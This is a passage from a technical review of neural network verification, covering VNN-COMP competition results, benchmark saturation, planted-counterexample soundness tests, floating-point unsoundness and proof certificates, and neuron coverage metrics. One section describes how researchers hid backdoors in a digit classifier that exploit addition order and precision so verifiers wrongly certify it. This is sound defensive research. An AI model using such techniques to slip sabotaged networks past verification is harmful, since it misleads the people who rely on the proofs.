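| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 |

Ranking the verifiers by the unscaled number of instances they settled gives the same top four but changes the order further down. Bright settled more instances than NNV or CORA but ranked below both in the scaled scoring, because 937 of its 2,048 came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. That benchmark contains almost a third of all the instances but counts for only 100 points.

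NeuralSAT probably missed third place because of the same benchmark. It settled 963 of the benchmark's instances, but the organisers counted another 86 answers as wrong, and the penalties reduced its score there to zero. If NeuralSAT had given no answer in those 86 cases, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

ACT, which finished tenth overall, was a real counterpart to tool C. It settled all 200 instances of a benchmark of small vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, came second on that benchmark, settling 123 instances and earning 61.5 points. It lost more points there than on all the other benchmarks combined, over two thirds of its total loss in the competition.

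Votes had a large effect on the winning margin. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* records that seven of the 24 benchmarks had been in the extended track a year earlier. α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65 points overall, and about 62 of those points came from these seven benchmarks.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines known methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound search that runs on graphics processors and that they describe as "maybe new". It got or tied for the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong.

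This is good evidence that an AI agent can help experts build a leading verifier quickly. It is weaker evidence of what a novice could do, since Bak had already created nnenum, an older verifier that finished eleventh. Most of the benchmarks also date from earlier competitions, so any team could test its tool on them during development. It is harder to tell how well Vibecheck would do on unfamiliar networks.

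### What a simple baseline reveals

SuperSimple uses only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN. It settled 1,551 instances on a machine without a graphics processor, almost half as many as the winner. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the report's authors, entered it partly to find out which benchmarks had become too easy.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. A standard attack is therefore enough to find most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, and the more complex methods of a leading verifier help mainly with proofs. The overall figure of one half somewhat overstates how well SuperSimple does across benchmarks, because 823 of the instances it settled came from the sentence classifiers. On the other 23 benchmarks it settled 728 instances, compared with 2,084 for α,β-CROWN.

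The results for single benchmarks are more useful:

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple settles | Best tool settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 149 | 150 |
| CORA (digits and colour images) | 180 | 147 | 152 |
| Distribution shift (digits) | 72 | 61 | 72 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 92 | 186 |
| ReluSplitter (partly digits) | 120 | 52 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 (colour photographs) | 200 | 33 | 160 |

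A benchmark can separate two good verifiers only through instances that one settles and the other doesn't. On the malware classifiers, a tool with no search leaves only one instance undecided, so a better search can settle at most one more. The CORA benchmark looks harder, since even the best tools left 28 instances undecided, but it also separates tools poorly, with six tools finishing within five instances of each other. Most of its instances are either easy enough for the simplest methods or too hard for even the leading tools.

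A benchmark can also stop separating the best tools while it still separates weaker ones. Reluplex made the aircraft networks famous in 2017, when some of the original queries ran for days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, but SuperSimple settled only half. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled every instance on ten of the 24 benchmarks, so the digit networks are among many that no longer separate these two leading tools.

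### How MNIST lost its place

The clearest early warning about digits came from a paper that introduced a new verifier, MN-BaB. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, compared it with existing tools on the first 1,000 test images. One of those tools was ERAN, which bounds groups of ReLUs together and can pass part of the problem to a mixed-integer solver. These are the results for three digit networks:

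| Network | ε | Survives attack | ERAN proves | ERAN's time per image | MN-BaB proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 0.12 | 73.2% | 73.2% | 38.4 s | 71.0% |
| ConvBig | 0.30 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 6.0 s | 78.3% |
| ConvSuper | 0.18 | 37.3% | 0.5% | 142.0 s | 19.2% |

On ConvSmall and ConvBig, ERAN had reached the upper limit set by the attack, to the nearest tenth of a percent, in under 50 seconds an image, so a later tool could be faster on these networks but could not prove more. Ferrari and colleagues concluded that such networks had become less relevant for testing new verifiers, and recommended networks with higher accuracy and less of the special training that makes proofs easier.

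On ConvSuper, which is also a digit network, the best tool left about 18% of the images undecided. α,β-CROWN also failed on many images with the 1,024-ReLU digit network that Ren and colleagues used. Verifiers had become very good on particular digit networks that researchers kept reusing, but this doesn't mean MNIST is solved, because the difficulty depends on the network, its training and the radius.

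MNIST nevertheless became less prominent in the competition. By 2022, the benchmarks for local robustness in image classifiers contained 17 networks, only two of them trained on MNIST. In 2026, three benchmarks in the regular track still include digits.

The first is the CORA benchmark, named after the verifier whose developers proposed it. It uses one network design, trained in three ways on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The time limits average 30 seconds, to encourage fast verification. The two best tools each found 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs, so the benchmark mostly tests how well a tool finds counterexamples. Because the score pools all three datasets, it doesn't show how hard MNIST is on its own.

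The distribution-shift benchmark alters digits more realistically than changing each pixel independently. It joins two networks. The first takes a digit and a short list of numbers describing a distortion, and draws a sheared (slanted) version of the digit. The second classifies the result. A verifier has to prove that the label stays correct for every list of numbers within a given distance of a typical distortion. Six tools settled all 72 instances, so this benchmark no longer separates the leading tools either.

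The third, ReluSplitter, makes old instances hard again by rewriting their networks so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing the networks' outputs. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen applied it to networks from earlier competitions, including fully connected MNIST classifiers.

A simple identity shows how this is possible. Take the two-input network from the previous section on the small square around (0.8, 0), where the first ReLU is always on and simply outputs z₁. For any value of z₁,

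z₁ = 0.8 + max(0, z₁ − 0.8) − max(0, 0.8 − z₁)

A programmer can therefore replace the one stable ReLU with two ReLUs that both switch at z₁ = 0.8, the midpoint of z₁'s range from 0.6 to 1. The lowest margin is still 0.7, but CROWN's best lower bound on it falls from 0.7 to 0.6 because CROWN now has to replace two bent graphs with straight lines. In a large network, many such losses can mean that a verifier needs a long search to prove a property it could otherwise have proved without splitting.

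The method restores some differences between tools. ACT and NeuralSAT each settled 108 of the 120 instances, PyRAT 94 and Bright 82. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120, with time limits three times as long on the rewritten instances as on the originals. The difficulty is also artificial, since nobody trains networks with such redundant neurons. A tool that recognised and undid the rewriting would do well here but gain little on ordinary networks.

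### How filtering changes a benchmark

Proposers often remove easy instances before a competition. This saves limited computing time, but the scores then reflect only the harder instances. The α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which both use colour photographs. SuperSimple then proved nothing on either benchmark, probably mainly because of this filter, although α-CROWN may also have been slow on such large networks without a graphics processor.

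The filter had removed exactly the images on which simple bounds work, so those scores are not evidence that simple bounds are useless on photographs. Likewise, α,β-CROWN's 127 proofs out of 200 instances do not mean that 63.5% of CIFAR-100 images are provably robust, because certified accuracy has to be measured on an unfiltered sample.

For the vision-transformer benchmark, the same team removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove and images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. The remaining instances are hard and have few known counterexamples, and the team warns that the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

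Proposing benchmarks might also give a team an advantage. The α,β-CROWN developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, and about half of their tool's lead over PyRAT came from those seven. However, Vibecheck outscored α,β-CROWN on the same seven, 646 points to 644. This suggests that the benchmarks are more likely to be difficult in ways that both leading tools handle well than to favor their proposers unfairly.

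Several organisers also compete, and the 2026 report has nine authors, six of whom belong to teams that entered tools. The networks, results and scoring scripts are public, so outsiders can recompute the ranking, but it is harder for them to correct for any bias in the choice of instances.

### Tuned tools and default settings

Teams see the benchmarks before they submit their tools, so they can tune their tools to them. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different sequence of methods depending on the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version of its tool and asks people to use the main version for anything other than reproducing the results. NeuralSAT came fourth without such tuning, so a tool can rank high without it, but nobody has measured how much tuning helped the others.

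*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as someone who had just installed them might use them. Five ran on CPUs and three on GPUs. The study collected 79 networks from earlier papers, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10, and checked 100 images for each network. Every verifier had an hour for each instance. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

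They also wanted to know what each tool adds to the others, which a count of settled instances cannot show. Let V be a set of verifiers and s(V) the number of instances that at least one of them settles. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is what the set loses without it:

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v)

Suppose verifiers A and B settle the same 90 instances and C settles 10 others. The marginal contributions of A and B are both zero, because removing either one loses no instances, while C's is 10. This seems to undervalue A and B, so the study also used the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how many new instances a verifier adds over every order in which the verifiers could join the set. A adds 90 if it joins before B and none if it joins after, so A and B each get 45, and C gets 10.

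The next table gives results for ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, with 2,500 instances per dataset. The shares sum to about 1 within each hardware group.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST settled | Share of marginal contributions, MNIST | Share of Shapley values, MNIST | CIFAR-10 settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | Processor | 1,799 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 841 |
| nnenum | Processor | 1,754 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 76 |
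| Marabou | Processor | 1,001 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Neurify | Processor | 871 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 915 |
| BaBSB | Processor | 358 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 307 |
| β-CROWN | Graphics | 2,247 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | Graphics | 2,103 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | Graphics | 1,188 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2,332 |

No verifier was best in every comparison. β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, but the other two GPU-based verifiers together solved almost all of the same ones. BaBSB solved the fewest but had the second-largest marginal contribution in its group. Rankings also changed with the dataset. In its group, nnenum ranked close to first on MNIST but last on colour images, while BaDNB went from last to first.

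Marabou was weak at small perturbation radii and competitive at large ones. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it accounted for 44% of the marginal contributions on MNIST among CPU-based verifiers. An MNIST comparison at one small radius would have missed most of that contribution.

These differences only partly reflect how good the tools are at proving things, because many failures were program errors. Often, the tool could not process a network's structure. Neurify, for example, rejected ordinary digit classifiers whose input had three dimensions. Program errors accounted for all 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on digits and 251 of β-CROWN's 253. β-CROWN therefore settled nearly every digit instance it could process at this radius. Such errors matter to practitioners, but they are little help in judging which proof method is stronger.

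König and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 competition and got a different result, with β-CROWN ahead of the other GPU tools almost everywhere. They think this is most likely because their own collection was larger and more varied, with 79 networks against 17. That may be right, but competitors in 2022 also had time to fix errors and tune their tools for the benchmarks. König and colleagues ran the tools at default settings, so their results also reflect the lack of that work. Running the competition versions on the 79 networks would help separate the two explanations.

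In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers required teams to fix their settings before the final test sets became public, which prevents tuning to particular images, though probably not to a known network. They also tried a second scoring method, which changed the ranking only by swapping NNV and nnenum in fifth and sixth place. For future competitions, Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning and a set of benchmarks reserved for measuring progress from year to year. Scores from different years are currently hard to compare because the benchmarks, the votes and the best tool on each benchmark can all change.

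## How do we know that a verifier's proofs are right?

A proof is much harder to check than a counterexample. A verifier may have to rule out counterexamples in thousands of subproblems before it reports that a digit classifier is locally robust, and one wrong bound can make the report false. A proof can fail in two ways. The verifier may contain a bug, or the proof may hold for the network in exact arithmetic but not for the rounded version that a computer runs.

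### The missing answer key

The most impressive proofs are those that only one tool can produce, which leaves no second result to check them against. VNN-COMP requires tools to submit evidence for a counterexample but not for a proof, so a tool gets points for a claimed proof unless a competitor finds a counterexample.

In 2023 Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. No participant had found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it called.

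The 2026 results on the same benchmark look similar. ACT ranked first with 200 answers, all of them proofs, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may all be right. Its self-check runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values fall inside the computed bounds, but this can only catch errors that show up on those inputs. Thirteen false proofs would have been enough to reduce ACT's score on the benchmark to zero, and nobody can currently say how many of the proofs, if any, are false.

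### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to supply some of the missing answers. They plant a counterexample in each test instance, so they know that the property is false. They also hide it from standard attacks, because a verifier that finds the counterexample straight away never attempts a proof. The construction has five steps:

1. Generate random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, and give each input one of two labels at random.
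2. For half of the inputs, pick a nearby point to serve as the counterexample. Each of its coordinates differs from the original by 98% to 100% of ε, so the point lies close to a corner of the permitted set.
3. Train a network to give the wrong label at the planted points and the right label wherever PGD attacks it.
4. Attack the finished network with PGD, using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Discard every instance that these attacks break.
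5. Run the verifiers. A reported proof on any remaining planted instance reveals a bug.

The inputs without planted counterexamples stay in the benchmark, so that a developer cannot assume every property is false.

The third step is difficult because training against PGD tends to repair the planted errors. Zhou and colleagues changed the training in two ways to keep them. It stops increasing the wrong label's lead once that lead reaches 0.01, which keeps the error too small for an attack to find easily. It also reuses up to 300 recent attacks on each input. When they trained only on the latest attack, no planted counterexample stayed hidden. In two of the finished networks, the planted points lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from a correctly classified point, although ε was 0.5 and 0.2.

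The finished benchmark has 26 networks of nine designs. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits neurons and one that splits inputs. Three of the four verifiers reported false proofs. The table lists every network on which a verifier failed.

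| Network | ε | Numbers per input | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs, α,β-CROWN (neurons / inputs) | False proofs, NeuralSAT (neurons / inputs) | False proofs, Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.2 | 75 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 0.5 | 25 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
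| Vision transformer | 0.2 | 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither could process the vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which had a bug in how it handled average-pooling layers. These layers replace each small window of an image with its mean, and auto_LiRPA was written as if the window always moves by its own width. When the windows overlapped or left gaps, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Comparing the two verifiers could easily have missed it, because they would often have given the same wrong answer. Agreement between tools is therefore weaker evidence when they share code, and SuperSimple also relies on auto_LiRPA. Marabou's developers suspected that its failure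 came from its interaction with part of the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench by always running out of time, so a pass may be little evidence that its proofs are right. α,β-CROWN produced no false proofs on the vision transformers, but it produced no proofs at all on them, even for the inputs without planted counterexamples.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug must be before SoundnessBench reveals it. One bug shrank the permitted set and the bounds on hidden neurons by a chosen fraction. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only when that fraction was between 26% and 50%. Another bug randomly discarded new pieces of the search, and the first false proof appeared when the tools discarded between 38% and 45% of them. Shrinking the permitted set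 by just over 2% leaves the planted point outside it, so the smaller bugs probably went undetected because the verifiers still couldn't finish a proof in time. SoundnessBench can show that a verifier has a serious bug, but it would miss many subtler ones.

VNN-COMP 2026 included a new version of the benchmark, with two networks and 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, so newer tools may be able to find hidden counterexamples that earlier tools missed. The organisers penalised eight of NeuralSAT's answers and one from α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark.

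### Networks built from logic puzzles

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built another VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, without hidden counterexamples. Each instance is a 3-SAT formula turned into a network with one hidden layer, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Any true and false values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds. Half of the 100 formulas are satisfiable.

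Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* how they know the answers for a similar set of 96 networks. To make a satisfiable formula, they choose the true and false values first, then add random clauses that agree with them. To make an unsatisfiable one, they start from the contradiction "A is true and A is false" and repeatedly replace a clause C with two clauses, "C, or B is true" and "C, or B is false". Whatever the value of B, one of the new clauses can hold only if C holds, so the longer formula is still impossible to satisfy.

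The networks must also reject inputs between 0 and 1, which stand for neither true nor false. Manino and colleagues require each input x to satisfy

x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0

The left-hand side is x for x up to ½ and 1 − x above ½, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. This closes the gap that Sälzer and Lange found in the original proof, which failed to rule out 0.5.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly. This is better evidence of soundness than a perfect record on ordinary benchmarks, because a false proof on any of the 50 satisfiable formulas would have been caught. But the networks have only one hidden layer and contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, so the bug in auto_LiRPA would not have affected any of the answers.

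### Why small networks suit this work

Every network in the original SoundnessBench has fewer inputs than an MNIST classifier. Zhou and colleagues compare using such networks to fuzzing in software engineering, where simple artificial inputs can expose bugs just as well as realistic ones. Large networks would make the test worse, because a verifier that times out or cannot read the network gives no answer to check. Even on these small networks, the verifiers often failed to finish.

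Small networks also help developers find out why a verifier gives a wrong answer. DelBugV, a tool by Elsaleh and Katz, takes a network that triggers such an error and shrinks it until only the part responsible remains.

One of the better arguments for small benchmarks is that they can expose errors that don't depend on the network's size. A wrong formula for average pooling is wrong at any size, so a grid of 25 numbers is enough to reveal it. The argument is weaker for errors that grow with the network, such as rounding errors that build up over millions of additions.

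### What rounding does to a proof

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, and hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may not use the same order every time.

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this guarantee theoretical soundness and contrasts it with practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output that the network can produce on the machine where it runs.

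They prove that the first does not guarantee the second. Suppose a machine may perform the additions in a sum in any order. Then there is a sum, and an order in which a verifier might add it up, for which interval bounds miss a result that the machine can produce. One of their own examples, in 64-bit arithmetic, shows how this happens:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, with 512 ones

Adding from left to right gives 512, then 2⁵³ + 512, then 512. The format can store each of these numbers exactly, so the verifier's interval contains only 512. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ ends with 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³ and every 1 is lost. The exact answer is 512, but the verifier's bounds exclude the 0 that the machine can output.

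CROWN and zonotopes have the same weakness, because on a sum of constants they reduce to interval calculations. Adding the numbers in a simple order, such as largest first, does not solve the problem, since that does not always produce the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard.

They tested the consequences on the 4,804-ReLU MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified at ε = 0.1. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above and use the result to switch on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that changes the network's answers. The network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on. In one version the backdoor switched on only in 32-bit arithmetic, and in another only in 64-bit arithmetic. In a third, it depended on the order of addition. Running in the PyTorch library on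 a graphics processor, this version scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test digits. A practically sound verifier would have proved none of these images robust. Every configuration failed on both the backdoor that responds to precision and the network that contains the sum of 512 ones. All ten passed an easier test, where ordinary interval bounds happen to cover the bad result.

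The precision backdoor is the stronger evidence, because it worked when the network ran. The backdoor that relies on a sum of 512 ones never triggered in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, but they argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, since users can rarely list every order in which their hardware might add numbers. All these networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the results matter most to someone who receives a network and its proof from a supplier they don't trust. In a classifier trained without sabotage, rounding is likely to change a verdict only where the margin between two classes is close to zero.

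Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that building one would require strong assumptions about the machine. If the machine always adds in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and interval bounds become sound again. Integer arithmetic would also help, because integer sums do not depend on order as long as they stay within range.

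Verifiers rarely have the information they need, because they usually read a network from a file in the ONNX exchange format, which lists its layers and weights but not the order of the additions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes other differences that arise when the network runs. The software may merge neighbouring layers to save time, or choose between several algorithms for the same convolution.

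### Verifying the program that runs

An alternative is to verify the code itself. Software verifiers, which check ordinary programs, can follow a calculation bit by bit, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested how well these tools work on neural networks by building NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 small C programs. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

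Every program comes with an expected answer. For functions of one number, Manino and colleagues often found it by trying every possible 32-bit input. This showed that rounding can break even simple properties. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input.

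Eight software verifiers had up to 900 seconds of processor time for each program. On average, they gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Even the largest network in the set is smaller than the 2×256 digit classifier common in verification papers, so these tools cannot yet check the actual code of an MNIST classifier.

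The study's results are also somewhat reassuring about honest networks. Manino and colleagues translated two older VNN-COMP benchmarks into C, reran the known counterexamples, and reproduced a failure for 206 of 208 false properties. But they had no comparable way to test the proofs, so they had to assume those verdicts were correct.

### When a counterexample almost counts

Rounding also affects the counterexamples used to refute a proof. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a small one. This difference caused the swap between fifth and sixth place.

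A tolerance slightly changes the property, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed version. Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise that the organisers adopted in 2026. The organisers run each reported counterexample through a fixed version of the same software. The input must lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output then violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and overrules any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot overrule a proof, so two tools can both earn points for opposite answers to the same instance.

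The organisers also count how often each tool gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. These are the 2026 totals for the regular track:

| Tool | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. The totals include both false proofs, which could lead someone to trust an unsafe network, and badly recorded counterexamples, which may still point to a real failure.

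Agate's total mostly reflects the second kind. A last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate's developer has since fixed the bug. On the sentence classifiers, the best tools found 662 counterexamples and the organisers penalised Agate 661 times, so Agate had probably found real failures but recorded them wrongly.

A low penalty total doesn't show that a tool is sound either. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a proof if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. On a benchmark of image generators, they credited it with nine proofs and no other tool with more than eight. The extra one is a well-informed guess, but it counts as a proof because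 there is no counterexample to it.

### Proofs that another program can check

The main safeguard is to make the verifier produce a proof, or certificate, that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this for Marabou. The certificate follows the search tree and shows why each finished piece contains no counterexample.

The two-input network from earlier, with margin m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, gives an example of such a reason. On the piece where both ReLUs are on, m equals 2.5 − 2x₁, so a counterexample would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5. But x₁ is at most 1, and doubling that condition gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate for this piece consists of the multipliers, 1 for the first condition and 2 for the second. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions like these cannot all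 hold.

The checker has to confirm that the pieces cover every case, and then multiply and add to find the contradiction in each. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found the multipliers, so users no longer have to trust most of the complicated code. If rounding causes the verifier to produce a false proof, the check fails on one of the pieces and the user gets a warning.

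Relying on a checked proof still requires trusting the checker. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, so it could make some of the same mistakes as the verifier. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) proposed a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presented a version with formal guarantees for the checker's code, including a proof of the Farkas lemma.

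Exact arithmetic slows checking, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so the 2023 design offers several modes that trade reliability for speed. Certificates can also become very long, because they need an entry for every piece of the search. No known method guarantees short certificates, and one may not exist. Finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in computer science.

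Few verifiers produce certificates so far. In their 2025 comparison of tools, Cordeiro and colleagues list Marabou, but not α,β-CROWN, as producing them. Developers of NeuralSAT and CORA have since published work on producing proofs. A checker written for one verifier does not work on another's search. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Requiring them would end the practice of accepting a proof because nobody has refuted it.

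Even a perfect checker would accept a proof about the sabotaged digit classifier with the 512 ones, because in exact arithmetic the sum is 512 and the backdoor stays off. To expose the backdoor, the certificate would have to cover every order of addition that the deployed machine might use, and the ONNX file does not list those orders.

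## Do neuron coverage scores show that a network has been well tested?

The evidence that a high coverage score means thorough testing is weak, both for digit classifiers and for larger networks. Researchers designed coverage criteria to help testers judge when they have tried enough images. Testers need such criteria because they can always try another image, whereas a verifier can stop once it has a proof or a counterexample.

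### From lines of code to neurons

In ordinary software, tests cannot reveal a bug in code they never run, so low code coverage is a reliable warning that testing is incomplete. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that code coverage is almost useless for neural networks, because the code does much the same arithmetic for every input, whatever weights the network has learned. For most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring the share of neurons that the tests activate instead.

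Their example is a network that sorts images into faces and cars, with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red. Few ordinary photographs activate both, so random testing would probably miss an error in which the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. Neuron coverage would not reveal this gap either, because it counts each neuron separately. An ordinary face and a red car are enough to cover both.

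The DeepXplore tool alters inputs both to raise neuron coverage and to make similar networks disagree. Pei and colleagues ran it on 15 networks and five datasets, including MNIST. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. They acknowledged that high coverage alone may not produce many errors, so the tool also looks for disagreements.

### How the scores work

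*Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input, as *RobOT* (2021) defines it:

NC = (neurons with output above t for some test input) / (all neurons)

Suppose a network has five neurons, with outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a tester runs two images:

| Neuron | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
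| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At t = 0, image A covers neurons 1, 2 and 5, and image B adds neuron 3, so the two images cover 80% of the five neurons. At t = 0.5, image A covers only neuron 1 and image B adds none, so coverage is 20%.

*K-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k equal sections and measures the fraction of all sections that the tests reach. If every neuron's range is 0 to 1 and k is 4, the two images together reach two sections for each of neurons 1, 2 and 3, and one section for each of neurons 4 and 5. That makes 8 of 20 sections, or 40%.

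*Surprise coverage* compares whole patterns of neuron outputs. It measures how far the pattern for each test image lies from the patterns for the training images, then divides the range of distances into buckets. If the buckets are 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, images at distances 0.4 and 2.7 cover two of the four, so the score is 50%. Versions of the criterion measure distance differently.

The tester has to choose t, k or the buckets, and that choice can affect the score more than the tests do. In one digit classifier with 478 neurons, the same kind of small test set scored 96% at t = 0 and 4% at t = 0.75.

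### Where the analogy breaks down

In ordinary software, testers often assume that inputs that run the same code will all succeed or all fail. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, point out that adversarial examples break this assumption. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found adversarial examples throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural images were sparse there. Passing one test in a region is therefore weak evidence that the network handles the region's other inputs correctly.

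The same paper argues that earlier studies may have credited coverage with errors it did not help to find. Those studies linked high coverage to finding many errors, but their tests came from searches for adversarial inputs, and such searches would probably have found errors anyway.

### An experiment with 2,095 test suites

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly tested the link between neuron coverage and test quality in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They built 2,095 test suites, or sets of test inputs, for four MNIST classifiers, two much larger CIFAR-10 classifiers, and two networks that steer a car from camera images. Each suite started as 100 images, which they altered with PGD or with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that fools the network. They also gave the attacks a second goal, to spread activity more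 evenly across a layer's neurons, which usually raised coverage.

They scored each suite in three ways:

- **Fault detection** is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong.
- **Naturalness** is how realistic the images look according to two standard measures, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance. Both were developed on photographs, so the study did not apply them to digits.
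- **Balance** is how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes. If pₖ is the share of answers naming class k, and there are C classes, the score is −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log C. It is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every answer is the same. For a digit classifier that answers "3" half the time and "8" the other half, it is about 0.30.

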